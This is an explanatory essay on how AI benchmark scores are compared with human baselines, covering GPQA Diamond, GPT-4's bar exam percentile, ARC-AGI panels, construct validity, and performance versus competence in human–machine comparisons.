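# Comparing AI with Human Intelligence, and What the Comparison Can Say About Timelines

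## What it means to say that an AI is at human level

People mostly describe what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do by comparing it with a person. They say a new model is "at PhD level", or that it finishes in an hour what takes an expert a day. They make the same comparisons when they argue about the future, because most predictions about AI give a date by which it will match or overtake people.

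Researchers have compared machines with people since the field began. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, to replace the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. This is an unusually complete comparison with humans because it has a task, a time limit and a passing mark.

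People also compare AI with humans for practical reasons. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that people already have a feel for what humans can and cannot do. A human reference therefore makes a score understandable to someone who has never seen the test. Anyone who wants to know what AI will automate also has to compare it with people, since people do those jobs now. Much the same is true of risk. For example, people fear that a chatbot could help somebody build a weapon, a task for which that person would otherwise need a human expert.

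A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Comparing those systems with people requires giving people the same tasks. The people whose performance stands for "human" are the comparison group, and their measured performance is the human baseline.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top systems score close to the highest level observed on it and the differences between them are too small to tell from noise. They found saturation in nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined. A benchmark is not necessarily saturated when systems reach human level on it. The top systems can all pass the human score and still differ considerably from one another, so the benchmark remains useful for comparing them.

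Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a given level of capability, such as AGI. Forecasters often define that level poorly. In April 2024, according to Axios' *AI's flawed human yardstick*, Elon Musk predicted AI "smarter than any one human" by the end of 2025, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that human-level AI was still far off. They may well have disagreed about the technology, but it is hard to tell by how much, because there was no agreed standard for judging either of them wrong.

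### The four parts of the claim

Nobody can check a claim that an AI is at human level without knowing which people the AI is compared with, on which tasks, under what conditions, and how good a result has to be to count as a match.

Whether an AI is at human level depends partly on which people it is compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school as the human baseline. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses a baseline of 24 people with research experience in the area of their task, some of them recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Each was paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. A model could outperform nearly everyone in the first group and still do worse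 than the second.

The choice of tasks can determine in advance whether an AI will be judged to be at human level. Zachary Lipton, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Axios the example of a calculator, which is far better than any person at arithmetic but much less capable at higher mathematics. Some evaluators grade tasks by how long a skilled person needs to do them, as in the "time horizon" measure, but they still have to choose the tasks.

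Whether an AI performs at human level can depend on the test conditions, which get less attention than they should. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how the company entered a model in that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contestants' rules (ten hours, six problems, at most 50 submissions for each), the model scored 213 points, which put it in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed the same model 10,000 submissions per problem on the same problems, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

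Burnell and colleagues want people and AI systems to work with the same instructions, answer format and tools. It is often impossible to find out whether a comparison met this standard. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks that pair images with text. Only 49 of the reports had a human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, developers should state how many people took part, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the AI's. If developers call the baseline "expert", they must also name the field of expertise.

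A definition of human level must also specify how well the AI has to perform compared with people. Burnell and colleagues consider two thresholds, scoring above the median person in their sample and reaching the 99th percentile. They mention the sample's maximum as a stricter threshold, though it is hard to put error bars on a maximum. *TasteVal* uses a kind of maximum. At least two experts attempt each task, and the best attempt becomes the "expert baseline", so an AI that falls short of it might still be better than the typical expert. The threshold can also be higher than any individual could reach. A hospital or a chip manufacturer does things that none of its employees could do alone, so an AI might surpass every person at some kind of work and still perform worse than an organisation.

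### GPQA Diamond, worked through

Many claims about "PhD-level" AI rest on GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a benchmark that David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023. It consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists, with four options each. In one sample question, which Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* reproduces, test-takers must use the lifetimes of two quantum states to pick the energy difference that would make the states clearly distinguishable.

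*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that experts, who had PhDs in the relevant field or were working towards one, got 65% of the questions right. Rein and colleagues put the figure at 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised afterwards. The questions are called "Google-proof" because highly skilled people from other fields got only 34%, even with unrestricted access to the web and an average of over half an hour per question. Blind guessing would give 25%.

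GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions, essentially those that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Companies usually report scores on this subset. Because the human answers determined which questions were included, using those same answers to score humans on the subset would overstate the experts' ability and understate the non-experts'. The human scores of 65% and 34% that Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* prints beside its Diamond results come from the wider collection.

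A fair baseline for Diamond needs new people, and in 2024 OpenAI recruited some, all with PhDs. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. Other publications that cite an expert figure of about 70% are probably using this result. OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many experts there were, how long they had, or what they could look up.

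GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, became the first model to outscore the recruited experts, with about 78%. On single attempts, o1 got 93% in physics, 69% in biology and 65% in chemistry. OpenAI didn't break down the experts' scores by subject, so we can't tell from its announcement whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. That hardly matters now, because GPT-5.2 reached 92% in December 2025, and by October 2026 Artificial Analysis listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%.

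At scores this high, GPQA no longer separates the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it as "clearly saturated" in May, and Vals AI has stopped running it on new releases. The top three models on Vals AI's final list, from September 2026, are within 0.75 percentage points of each other, or about one and a half questions.

Akhtar and colleagues measure a test's saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which gives a ratio R, and then computing exp(−R²). The result is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error. For Vals AI's top five, which run from 95.45% down to 93.94%, it is about 0.97, and Akhtar and colleagues label anything from 0.9 upwards "very high" saturation. The exact value depends on their cautious choice to estimate the standard error as if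 the test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. With all 198 questions, the index would be about 0.64, or "moderate". The gap is smaller than its standard error under both estimates.

GPT-6 Astra did better than a group of experts with PhDs on the 198 multiple-choice questions in GPQA Diamond. It answers about 96% of them correctly, while the experts answered just under 70%, working under conditions that OpenAI did not describe. More time or better reference works might have raised the experts' score, but it would have to rise by about 26 points to match the model's.

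"Better than a PhD" is still the wrong summary, partly because of the comparison group. In the original study the experts answered questions in their own field, so the 65% is the score of a panel of biologists, physicists and chemists. Probably none of them could have scored that well in all three subjects, as the models routinely do, so the comparison understates the AI's breadth. But it also overstates the AI's ability in another respect, because the work of people with PhDs does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that the result did not mean o1 was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

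### The score, the ability and the job

Saying that an AI is at human level can mean that it matches people on a test, that it has the ability the test is meant to measure (such as scientific reasoning), or that it can do the work of people who have that ability. Among humans these tend to go together. Somebody who does very well on a graduate physics exam, for example, can usually do other physics as well. This is presumably why people so easily move from one claim to the next.

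*Measurement to Meaning* (2025), by Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues, examines the step from a benchmark score to a claim about a broader ability, using GPQA as its main example. It distinguishes a criterion, which can be measured directly (accuracy on a certain kind of science question), from a construct, which can only be inferred (reasoning). A GPQA score is decent evidence about the criterion. But *Measurement to Meaning* finds the evidence in the original GPQA paper too thin to support claims about general reasoning, because nobody had checked whether scores correlate with other measures of reasoning, or whether the questions test reasoning rather than specialist knowledge and memory. These are questions of construct validity, the psychologists' term for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A claim about medical diagnosis would also need evidence linking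 scientific reasoning to medical reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues also wrote a version for policymakers, Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), which considers GPQA itself rigorous and blames the inflated claims about it on how people interpret and market the results.

A model can score high on a test and still do poorly on tasks closer to real work. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2, which scored 92% on GPQA, scored 25% on a set of 60 research subtasks written by working scientists, where a solution passed if it earned at least 7 of 10 points on a marking scheme. Even these subtasks were self-contained written problems that required no laboratory work and no decisions about what was worth studying. The 25% figure is a year old, which is a long time in this field, and current models may do better. Still, the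 same model had both scores at the same time, so its GPQA score was a poor guide to how it would do on the research subtasks. Burnell and colleagues, whose own proposal consists of cognitive tests, say that such tests cannot replace trials of a system on the actual work it is going to do.

Failing a test item is also weak evidence that a system can't do the job. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed a particular grade-school arithmetic problem that people also get wrong. The report suggested that such slips probably have little practical importance, because a system that makes one in the middle of a larger task is more likely to notice and correct it.

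Definitions of AGI divide along the same lines. According to Burnell and colleagues' short history of the term, Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997. He defined it in terms of work, as systems that could take over at almost any point in an operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Shane Legg came up with the term independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The definition there is based on ability, meaning solving a variety of complex problems and learning to solve new ones, and doesn't mention people. Burnell and colleagues would track progress by test scores, comparing a system with the range of adult performance on each of ten mental faculties. AI could meet these three definitions years apart, so two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI could still give different dates for "AGI" because they define it differently.

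## Which humans: choosing and measuring the comparison group

The same AI score can be above, at or below human level, depending on which humans it is compared with. In a hypothetical example, an AI answers 70% of the questions on a chemistry test correctly, and three groups of people take the test under the same conditions.

| Comparison group | Average score of the group | Score of the AI | Verdict on the AI |
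|---|---|---|---|
| Adults recruited online | 45% | 70% | Above human level |
| Final-year chemistry students | 70% | 70% | At human level |
| Professional chemists | 85% | 70% | Below human level |

All three verdicts are true, and which one matters depends on the question. A company considering replacing its chemists with the AI needs the bottom row. The top row is more relevant to anyone worried that AI will give untrained people dangerous skills, because it compares the AI with the people who might use it.

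### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test American law graduates take to become lawyers, with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-4 is now outdated, but the dispute over its score is a clear example of how a percentile depends on who else took the exam.

GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam, which OpenAI said put it in the top 10% of test takers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, tried to find out where that percentile came from. OpenAI didn't give a source, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. The figure fits an unofficial chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July, and the median score is about 264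 in February, compared with about 282 in July.

On a chart of July scores, GPT-4 drops to the 68th percentile. Some July candidates are retaking the exam, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's percentile among first-time candidates and got the 62nd. This estimate is rougher because the exam's organisers publish first-timers' average score on the multiple-choice half but not the spread. Martínez assumed that total scores follow a bell curve and estimated its width from New York's pass rate.

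To compare GPT-4 with people who qualify as lawyers, Martínez then excluded everyone who failed. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. Out of every 100 first-timers, GPT-4 outscores 62, including the 31 who fail. It therefore outscores 31 of the 69 who pass, or 45%. (The paper's abstract says 48%, which is the figure for a score of 300.) On the essay half of the exam, GPT-4 outscores about 15% of those who pass.

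VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion. Martínez questions how they marked the essays, since they didn't use the official marking scheme. But GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez accepts that the essay marks would have to be wildly wrong for it to have failed.

In Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez says that first-time candidates seem to be the most accurate comparison group, or people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with an actual lawyer. But people who passed are an imperfect stand-in for practising lawyers, because they had just prepared for this exam. A lawyer with twenty years' experience might well do worse on it.

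### Crowd workers, students and specialists

The bar exam at least has results from tens of thousands of people. For most AI benchmarks, researchers have to recruit people to take the test, and they often use whoever is easiest to recruit, which statisticians call a convenience sample.

The cheapest recruits are crowd workers, who do small tasks online for pay. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave 1,729 of them puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. On the harder half of the public puzzles, the crowd workers averaged 64% with three attempts at each. About a third of them solved every puzzle they tried and a sixth solved none, but each person got only five puzzles,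 so some of that spread is luck.

The benchmark's earlier human scores, 97% and 98%, were much higher. They came from two people tested on a separate set of private puzzles (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The difference probably isn't due to easier private puzzles, because *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the public puzzles as generally easier. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 with a lower computing budget and 88% with a higher one. Both scores are well above the crowd workers' average and well below the two individuals' scores.

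Tests of expert knowledge need specialists in the subject being tested, who are harder to find. The experts behind the GPQA baseline answered questions only in their own field, and the evaluation organisation METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks it gives to AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that recruited about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. Eight teams had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. The problems covered four advanced fields, and no team had an expert in all four. The group was partly a convenience sample, because most participants came from the Boston area, which has few specialists in analysis.

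A comparison group can be wider without being fairer. Romero and colleagues want to calibrate AI scores to the world population, but acknowledge that this includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which may make "human level" easier for AI to reach. Burnell and colleagues propose testing adults with secondary education, who would be harder to beat.

### The best person and the pooled panel

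Researchers also have to decide how to turn many people's results into one number. The average is the obvious choice, but some use the best result, as *TasteVal* does. The best result gets harder to beat with each added expert. If an AI were exactly as good as the experts, so that only luck decided who did better on a given task, it would beat the better of two experts one time in three, and the best of ten one time in eleven.

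A pooled panel is a stricter standard still when researchers apply it to a whole test, because they count a task as solved if anyone in the group solved it. Crowd workers averaged 64% on the harder ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but the score rose to 98.8% when LeGris and colleagues pooled the same answers. If n people each have an independent chance p of solving a task, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A panel of ten therefore has an 89% chance of solving a task that only one person in five can solve.

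At the MIT competition, the average team solved 19% of the problems and the best teams about 26%. Together, the eight teams solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the stronger models of the time, solved 22%. It beat the average team by less than one problem out of 23 and did clearly worse than the eight teams combined.

Epoch AI considered the average a little too low as a human baseline because of the missing experts. It considered the pooled score too high because people got eight attempts at each problem and the model got only one. It settled on a baseline between the two, 20–30% for these problems. The pooled score also assumes that somebody can tell which of the eight teams has the right answer, which a real group of mathematicians would have to work out.

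Pooling people's results is reasonable for showing that people can solve every task on a test, but it doesn't measure how well any one person would do.

### How people scored 100% on ARC-AGI-2

The human score on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to ARC-AGI-1, is easy to misread in this way. When the non-profit ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2025, its results table listed a "human panel" at 100% and the AI systems at 4% or less (ARC Prize, 2025).

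Chollet and colleagues brought 407 members of the public into a conference room for 90-minute sessions and tried out far more puzzles than they needed. They kept a puzzle as a candidate only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two attempts. Each puzzle in the three 120-puzzle sets that ARC Prize uses for evaluation had to have been solved by at least two people. The panel was bound to score 100% because the researchers had removed the puzzles it would have failed.

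Requiring at least two people to solve a puzzle doesn't guarantee that most people can. If one person in five can solve it and ten people try, there is a 62% chance that at least two succeed, so some puzzles that most people can't solve will have met the requirement.

The average person's score is unclear. The launch table lists it as 60%. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the puzzles' download page, gives 66% for the public evaluation set. Chollet and colleagues report 75% when they aggregate by puzzle, but that average seems to include the training puzzles, many of which are easier.

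The lowest estimate comes from *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong. AI systems get their leaderboard scores on a "semi-private" set of 120 puzzles, so the post estimates how people did on the same puzzles. A chart in the technical report suggests that about 4.8 people solved each one, on average. ARC Prize had said that about nine or ten people attempted each puzzle. Dividing 4.8 by nine gives 53%, the post's current figure, and dividing it by ten gives 48%, the figure in an earlier version.

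This estimate may well be too low. It relies on a chart and an approximate number of attempts, and ARC Prize says it matched the public and semi-private sets for difficulty, which is hard to reconcile with averages of 66% and 53%. The test conditions probably also lowered people's scores. Participants had limited time and earned a fixed fee plus $5 for each puzzle they solved, so it made financial sense to give up on a hard puzzle and move to the next. Chollet and colleagues counted any puzzle that someone looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt.

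The choice between these figures changes the date on which AI "passed humans" on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2025 ARC Prize (2025) reported a verified score of 54% for a system that the company Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one point above the forum estimate but below both of ARC Prize's own averages. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. This is far above any estimate of the average person's score, but a reader who takes the panel's 100% for a typical human score would conclude that AI is still behind.

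ARC Prize's next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard for each level used to be the second-best human player. On at least one level, this rewarded a lucky early choice. The standard is now the median player, so a score of 100% means roughly typical human efficiency.

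ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people finished each game. In the 25 games for which it has published results, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished the hardest.

### Measuring the group properly

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that human baselines in general need to be more rigorous and more transparent. They reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation to develop recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting baselines, then turned these into a checklist and used it to assess 115 published baselines. They concluded that existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although developers often call their models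 "super-human". Researchers can also use the checklist to plan and report their own baselines.

Readers can't judge a human baseline without knowing how many people took part. *HumanVQA* audited image benchmarks and found that 28% of the reports gave a human score without the number of participants. Suppose that individual scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The average of nine randomly chosen people then has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points (1.96 × 15/√9), while the average of a hundred has a margin of about 3 points. Nine people would be enough to confirm that an AI with a 26-point lead is ahead of the human average, but too few to confirm it for an AI with a 3-point lead.

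Researchers need larger samples to compare AI with the best human performers. Burnell and colleagues' stricter threshold is the 99th percentile, and a random sample of a hundred people has a 37% chance of including nobody from the top 1%. A larger sample doesn't correct bias in who takes part, however. Testing ten thousand crowd workers would give a very precise average for crowd workers, but that average could still differ from the general population's.

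People who drop out add further uncertainty. LeGris and colleagues reported an average score of 64% on the harder ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, but about a quarter of the participants left before finishing. The average would have been about 56% if they had failed all their remaining puzzles and about 69% if they had solved them all. LeGris and colleagues consider both assumptions unrealistic, but publishing the range makes the 64% easier to interpret.

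Like GPQA Diamond, *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark whose makers chose the questions by looking at the human answers. Its tasks are short and meant to be easy for people. Four people tried each of 315 candidate tasks and got 80.3% of their answers right. The researchers dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, and after further selection kept 136. On these, the same people's answers were 90.8% correct. This figure could not have been below 75%, whatever the people's ability, because every remaining task had at least three correct answers out of four.

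Carrying a human score over from one set of questions to another is just as risky. The problems at the MIT competition had a different mix of difficulty from FrontierMath as a whole. Epoch AI tried to correct for this by reweighting the results, which raised the average team's score from 19% to about 30%. But the same method gave o4-mini a predicted score of about 37% on the full benchmark, and its actual score was 19%, so Epoch AI doubted the correction.

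Even with the same people and questions, the test conditions can determine whether people or AI models score higher. In the main experiment in *HumanVQA*, people answered questions about pictures under several conditions. When they saw each picture for only 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, they got 67% right, and 13 of the 20 AI models did better. When they read the question first and looked for as long as they wanted, they got 81% right, and only six models did better. The second condition is closer to how the models take the test, since the models get the question and the picture together.

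The number of attempts also affects the human score. ARC Prize's launch table for ARC-AGI-2 lists an average human score of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1, which matches the crowd workers' average with three attempts. The AI systems in the table had two attempts. The crowd workers averaged 60.2% with two, so the table appears to overstate the human score by four percentage points.

An obvious objection is the cost. Based on the number of sessions and the fee for each, the attendance fees alone for ARC-AGI-2 must have come to between $59,000 and $77,000. Experts cost more per person. AI developers release new models every few months and report results on dozens of benchmarks, so they can't be expected to pay for a large expert study each time.

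Researchers can reuse a human baseline. As long as the questions and conditions stay the same, they can compare each new model with the people they have already tested. Small studies are good enough when the gap between human and AI scores is large, provided that the participants come from the right group. Sometimes no human baseline is better than a poor one. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, allows developers to omit the human baseline if they explain why it would be inappropriate or infeasible and give another point of reference, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

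## What a test score shows about ability in people and in machines

Suppose researchers recruit the right chemists, test enough of them, and find that the average chemist and an AI model both score 70%. One might still know more chemistry than the other, because different abilities can produce the same score.

Psychologists often check a test's construct validity (whether it measures the ability it is said to measure) by comparing it with other tests. People who do well on a new reasoning test should also do well on other reasoning tests (convergent validity). Their scores should be less closely related to scores on tests of something else, such as vocabulary (discriminant validity). If scores on a "reasoning" test are just as closely related to vocabulary scores, the test probably isn't measuring reasoning in particular.

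Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted both checks to AI. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, labelled each benchmark with the concept its makers meant it to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. They dropped eight benchmarks that were saturated or had formatting problems. The rankings from a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark were about as similar as those from two reasoning benchmarks. The researchers also predicted models' answers to individual questions, first assuming that a pair of benchmarks measured one ability and then that each measured a separate one. When the pair was a knowledge benchmark and a reasoning benchmark, assuming separate abilities hardly improved the predictions.

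The way researchers score a benchmark can matter more to how models rank on it than its subject does. Among benchmarks for reasoning, reading comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. BBQ, a well-known benchmark for social bias, ranks models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or just because it reasons badly.

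The close correlation between knowledge and reasoning scores in Desai and colleagues' study doesn't prove that the two abilities are the same thing in AI. The open models they tested ranged from half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 685 billion, and big models tend to beat small ones at everything. Vocabulary and arithmetic scores would also be closely correlated in a group of children aged six to sixteen, because older children are better at both. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate out this kind of general ability. Their result does mean that a high score on a reasoning benchmark is poor evidence that a model is good at reasoning in particular, rather than knowledgeable or good in general.

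### The same test in two groups

Comparing people with AI also requires measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in both groups. If θ is a test-taker's ability and g is the group they belong to, the condition is

P(correct answer | θ, g) = P(correct answer | θ)

for every question. In words, two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting a question right, whichever group they come from. A maths test made up of long word problems in English doesn't meet this condition for recent immigrants, who will score lower than native speakers with the same ability in maths.

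An exam could fail the condition with AI if a model had memorised some of the answers. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 40 of the 100 questions and can work out half of the other 60, so it scores 70. A student who has never seen any of the questions also scores 70. The student can work out 70% of such questions and the model only 50%, so the model would do much worse on a new exam.

Even when a model hasn't memorised the answers, an exam that predicts a person's wider ability may not predict the model's. An exam for people only has to test things that people differ in. The bar exam doesn't check whether candidates can follow a conversation with a client, or remember on Thursday what the client told them on Monday, because nearly everyone who passes can do these things. Examiners can assume that people have these untested skills, but they would have to test a model for them.

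The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that tests designed for people assume the test-taker hasn't memorised thousands of books and a large part of the internet. GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that it had seen the earlier problems. Models can also get answers right for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. A neural network reported in 2018 was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, but it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture, because photographs of malignant lesions more often included one.

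In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) count the use of tests made for humans among five human-centred assumptions that they think hold back research on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. Exam scores can still be useful for models, but researchers have to establish what the scores predict in models rather than assume the link that holds in people.

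### Performance and competence

A test can understate a machine's ability as well as overstate it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, covers both possibilities with a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge. People who say "I swimmed yesterday" by accident still know how to conjugate the verb.

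Confusing them leads to two opposite errors. One is crediting a model with an ability because it did well on a weak test, as with the network that relied on rulers. The other is denying that a model has an ability because something irrelevant lowered its score.

Psychologists who study infants have long had to avoid mistaking poor performance for a lack of knowledge. Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea that things fall. But when researchers showed them puppet shows, they stared longer at an object floating unsupported in the air than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them. They apparently knew about gravity but had poor control of their hands.

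Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't speak, but that might only be because of the shape of their vocal tract. So in the 1970s researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. That failure is much better evidence that he lacked the ability to learn a language than his inability to speak.

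Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair", with an example of each from image recognition:

- Researchers can give the machine human limitations. Tiny changes to a photograph of a cat, too small for people to see, can make a network classify it as a dog. When researchers made the network look through a simulated retina, the changes needed to fool it became visible, and people who glimpsed the altered cat also tended to call it a dog.
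- Researchers can give people the machine's limitations. Some networks label meaningless striped patterns "crossword puzzle", which seems bizarre until one remembers that they have to choose a label from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- Researchers can give each a different version of the task. People recognise objects from small fragments of a picture until the fragment shrinks below a certain size, when they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to get worse gradually instead. But the experimenters had chosen the fragments to suit people, and with fragments chosen to suit the networks, the networks also failed suddenly.

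In one comparison, Firestone could find no unfair obstacle to explain the machines' failure and concluded that the difference from people was real, at least for the networks tested. Researchers had trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. Those networks are old now, but it is still right to check for unfair obstacles, because a failure is stronger evidence of a real difference when someone has looked for another explanation and found none.

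### Anthropocentric bias

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers readily suspect that a language model with a good score lacks the competence being tested, but rarely suspect that a model with a bad score has it. They call this anthropocentric bias, meaning that researchers judge models by human standards without justifying those standards. They suspect that it comes from a reasonable wish to avoid the opposite mistake of seeing human qualities in machines that don't have them.

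They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, so they don't have to decide whether a machine can "know" anything. They also describe two forms of the bias.

The first mistake, "auxiliary oversight", is to assume that failing a test always shows a lack of the ability tested. Sometimes the task includes an irrelevant extra demand. Small language models often do badly when researchers ask them which of two sentences is better English. Yet the same models may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", so they track the grammar but have trouble answering questions about it. Sometimes a model fails a problem because it can't do enough computation, and solves it when allowed to write out its reasoning before answering. Sometimes one process inside a network interferes with another. Researchers found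 that a small network had learned a general method for a kind of addition but kept making mistakes until it lost the answers it had memorised earlier.

The second form, "mechanistic chauvinism", is dismissing a model's success because it doesn't solve the problem the way people do. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of addition. A model that looked up every sum in a memorised table wouldn't be competent at addition, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't in the table. But a model with a general method would be competent even if no human adds that way.

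Their clearest case of an unfair comparison concerns nested grammar, as in "The dogs that the man who owns the shop feeds are hungry", where "are" has to agree with "dogs" across two other clauses. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult nested sentences better than language models did. Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2023 that the people had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he added a few worked examples to the models' prompts to compensate, the models did as well as the people or better, including on sentences with deeper nesting than any the people had faced.

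The danger here is that a model's defenders can find an excuse for any failure. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies, including puzzles with strings of letters (if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell repeated the letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet. People did about as well as before and the models did substantially worse, so Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, a skill separate from analogy and one the models of the time were bad at.

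Both sides accepted the scores but disagreed about what the ability includes. An excuse like this one is useful only if it makes a prediction. If counting was the problem, models should recover when they get help only with counting, as Lampinen's models did when they got examples. Millière and Rathkopf would also look inside the network to see which process failed.

### The theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe and want. The debate about whether language models have it is mostly over, but it included both of the errors Firestone describes.

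In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models stories of the kind psychologists use with children. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. A GPT-3.5 model from late 2022 solved 93% of the tasks, about as many as nine-year-olds do. Within weeks another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, made small changes to the stories. When the bag was transparent, the model still predicted that Sam would believe the label.

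Kosinski's final version, published in 2024, had much stricter controls. Each of its 40 tasks came in eight variants, some with characters whose beliefs were true, and a model had to get all eight right to earn credit for a task. The 2022 model now solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4, tested in 2023, solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to the performance of six-year-olds.

The opposite error appeared in 2024, when James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a large sample of people. GPT-4 matched or beat people at understanding hints and false beliefs, but did badly at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. It had usually made the right inference but didn't commit to it when the story left any room for doubt. It did well when the researchers asked which explanation was more likely.

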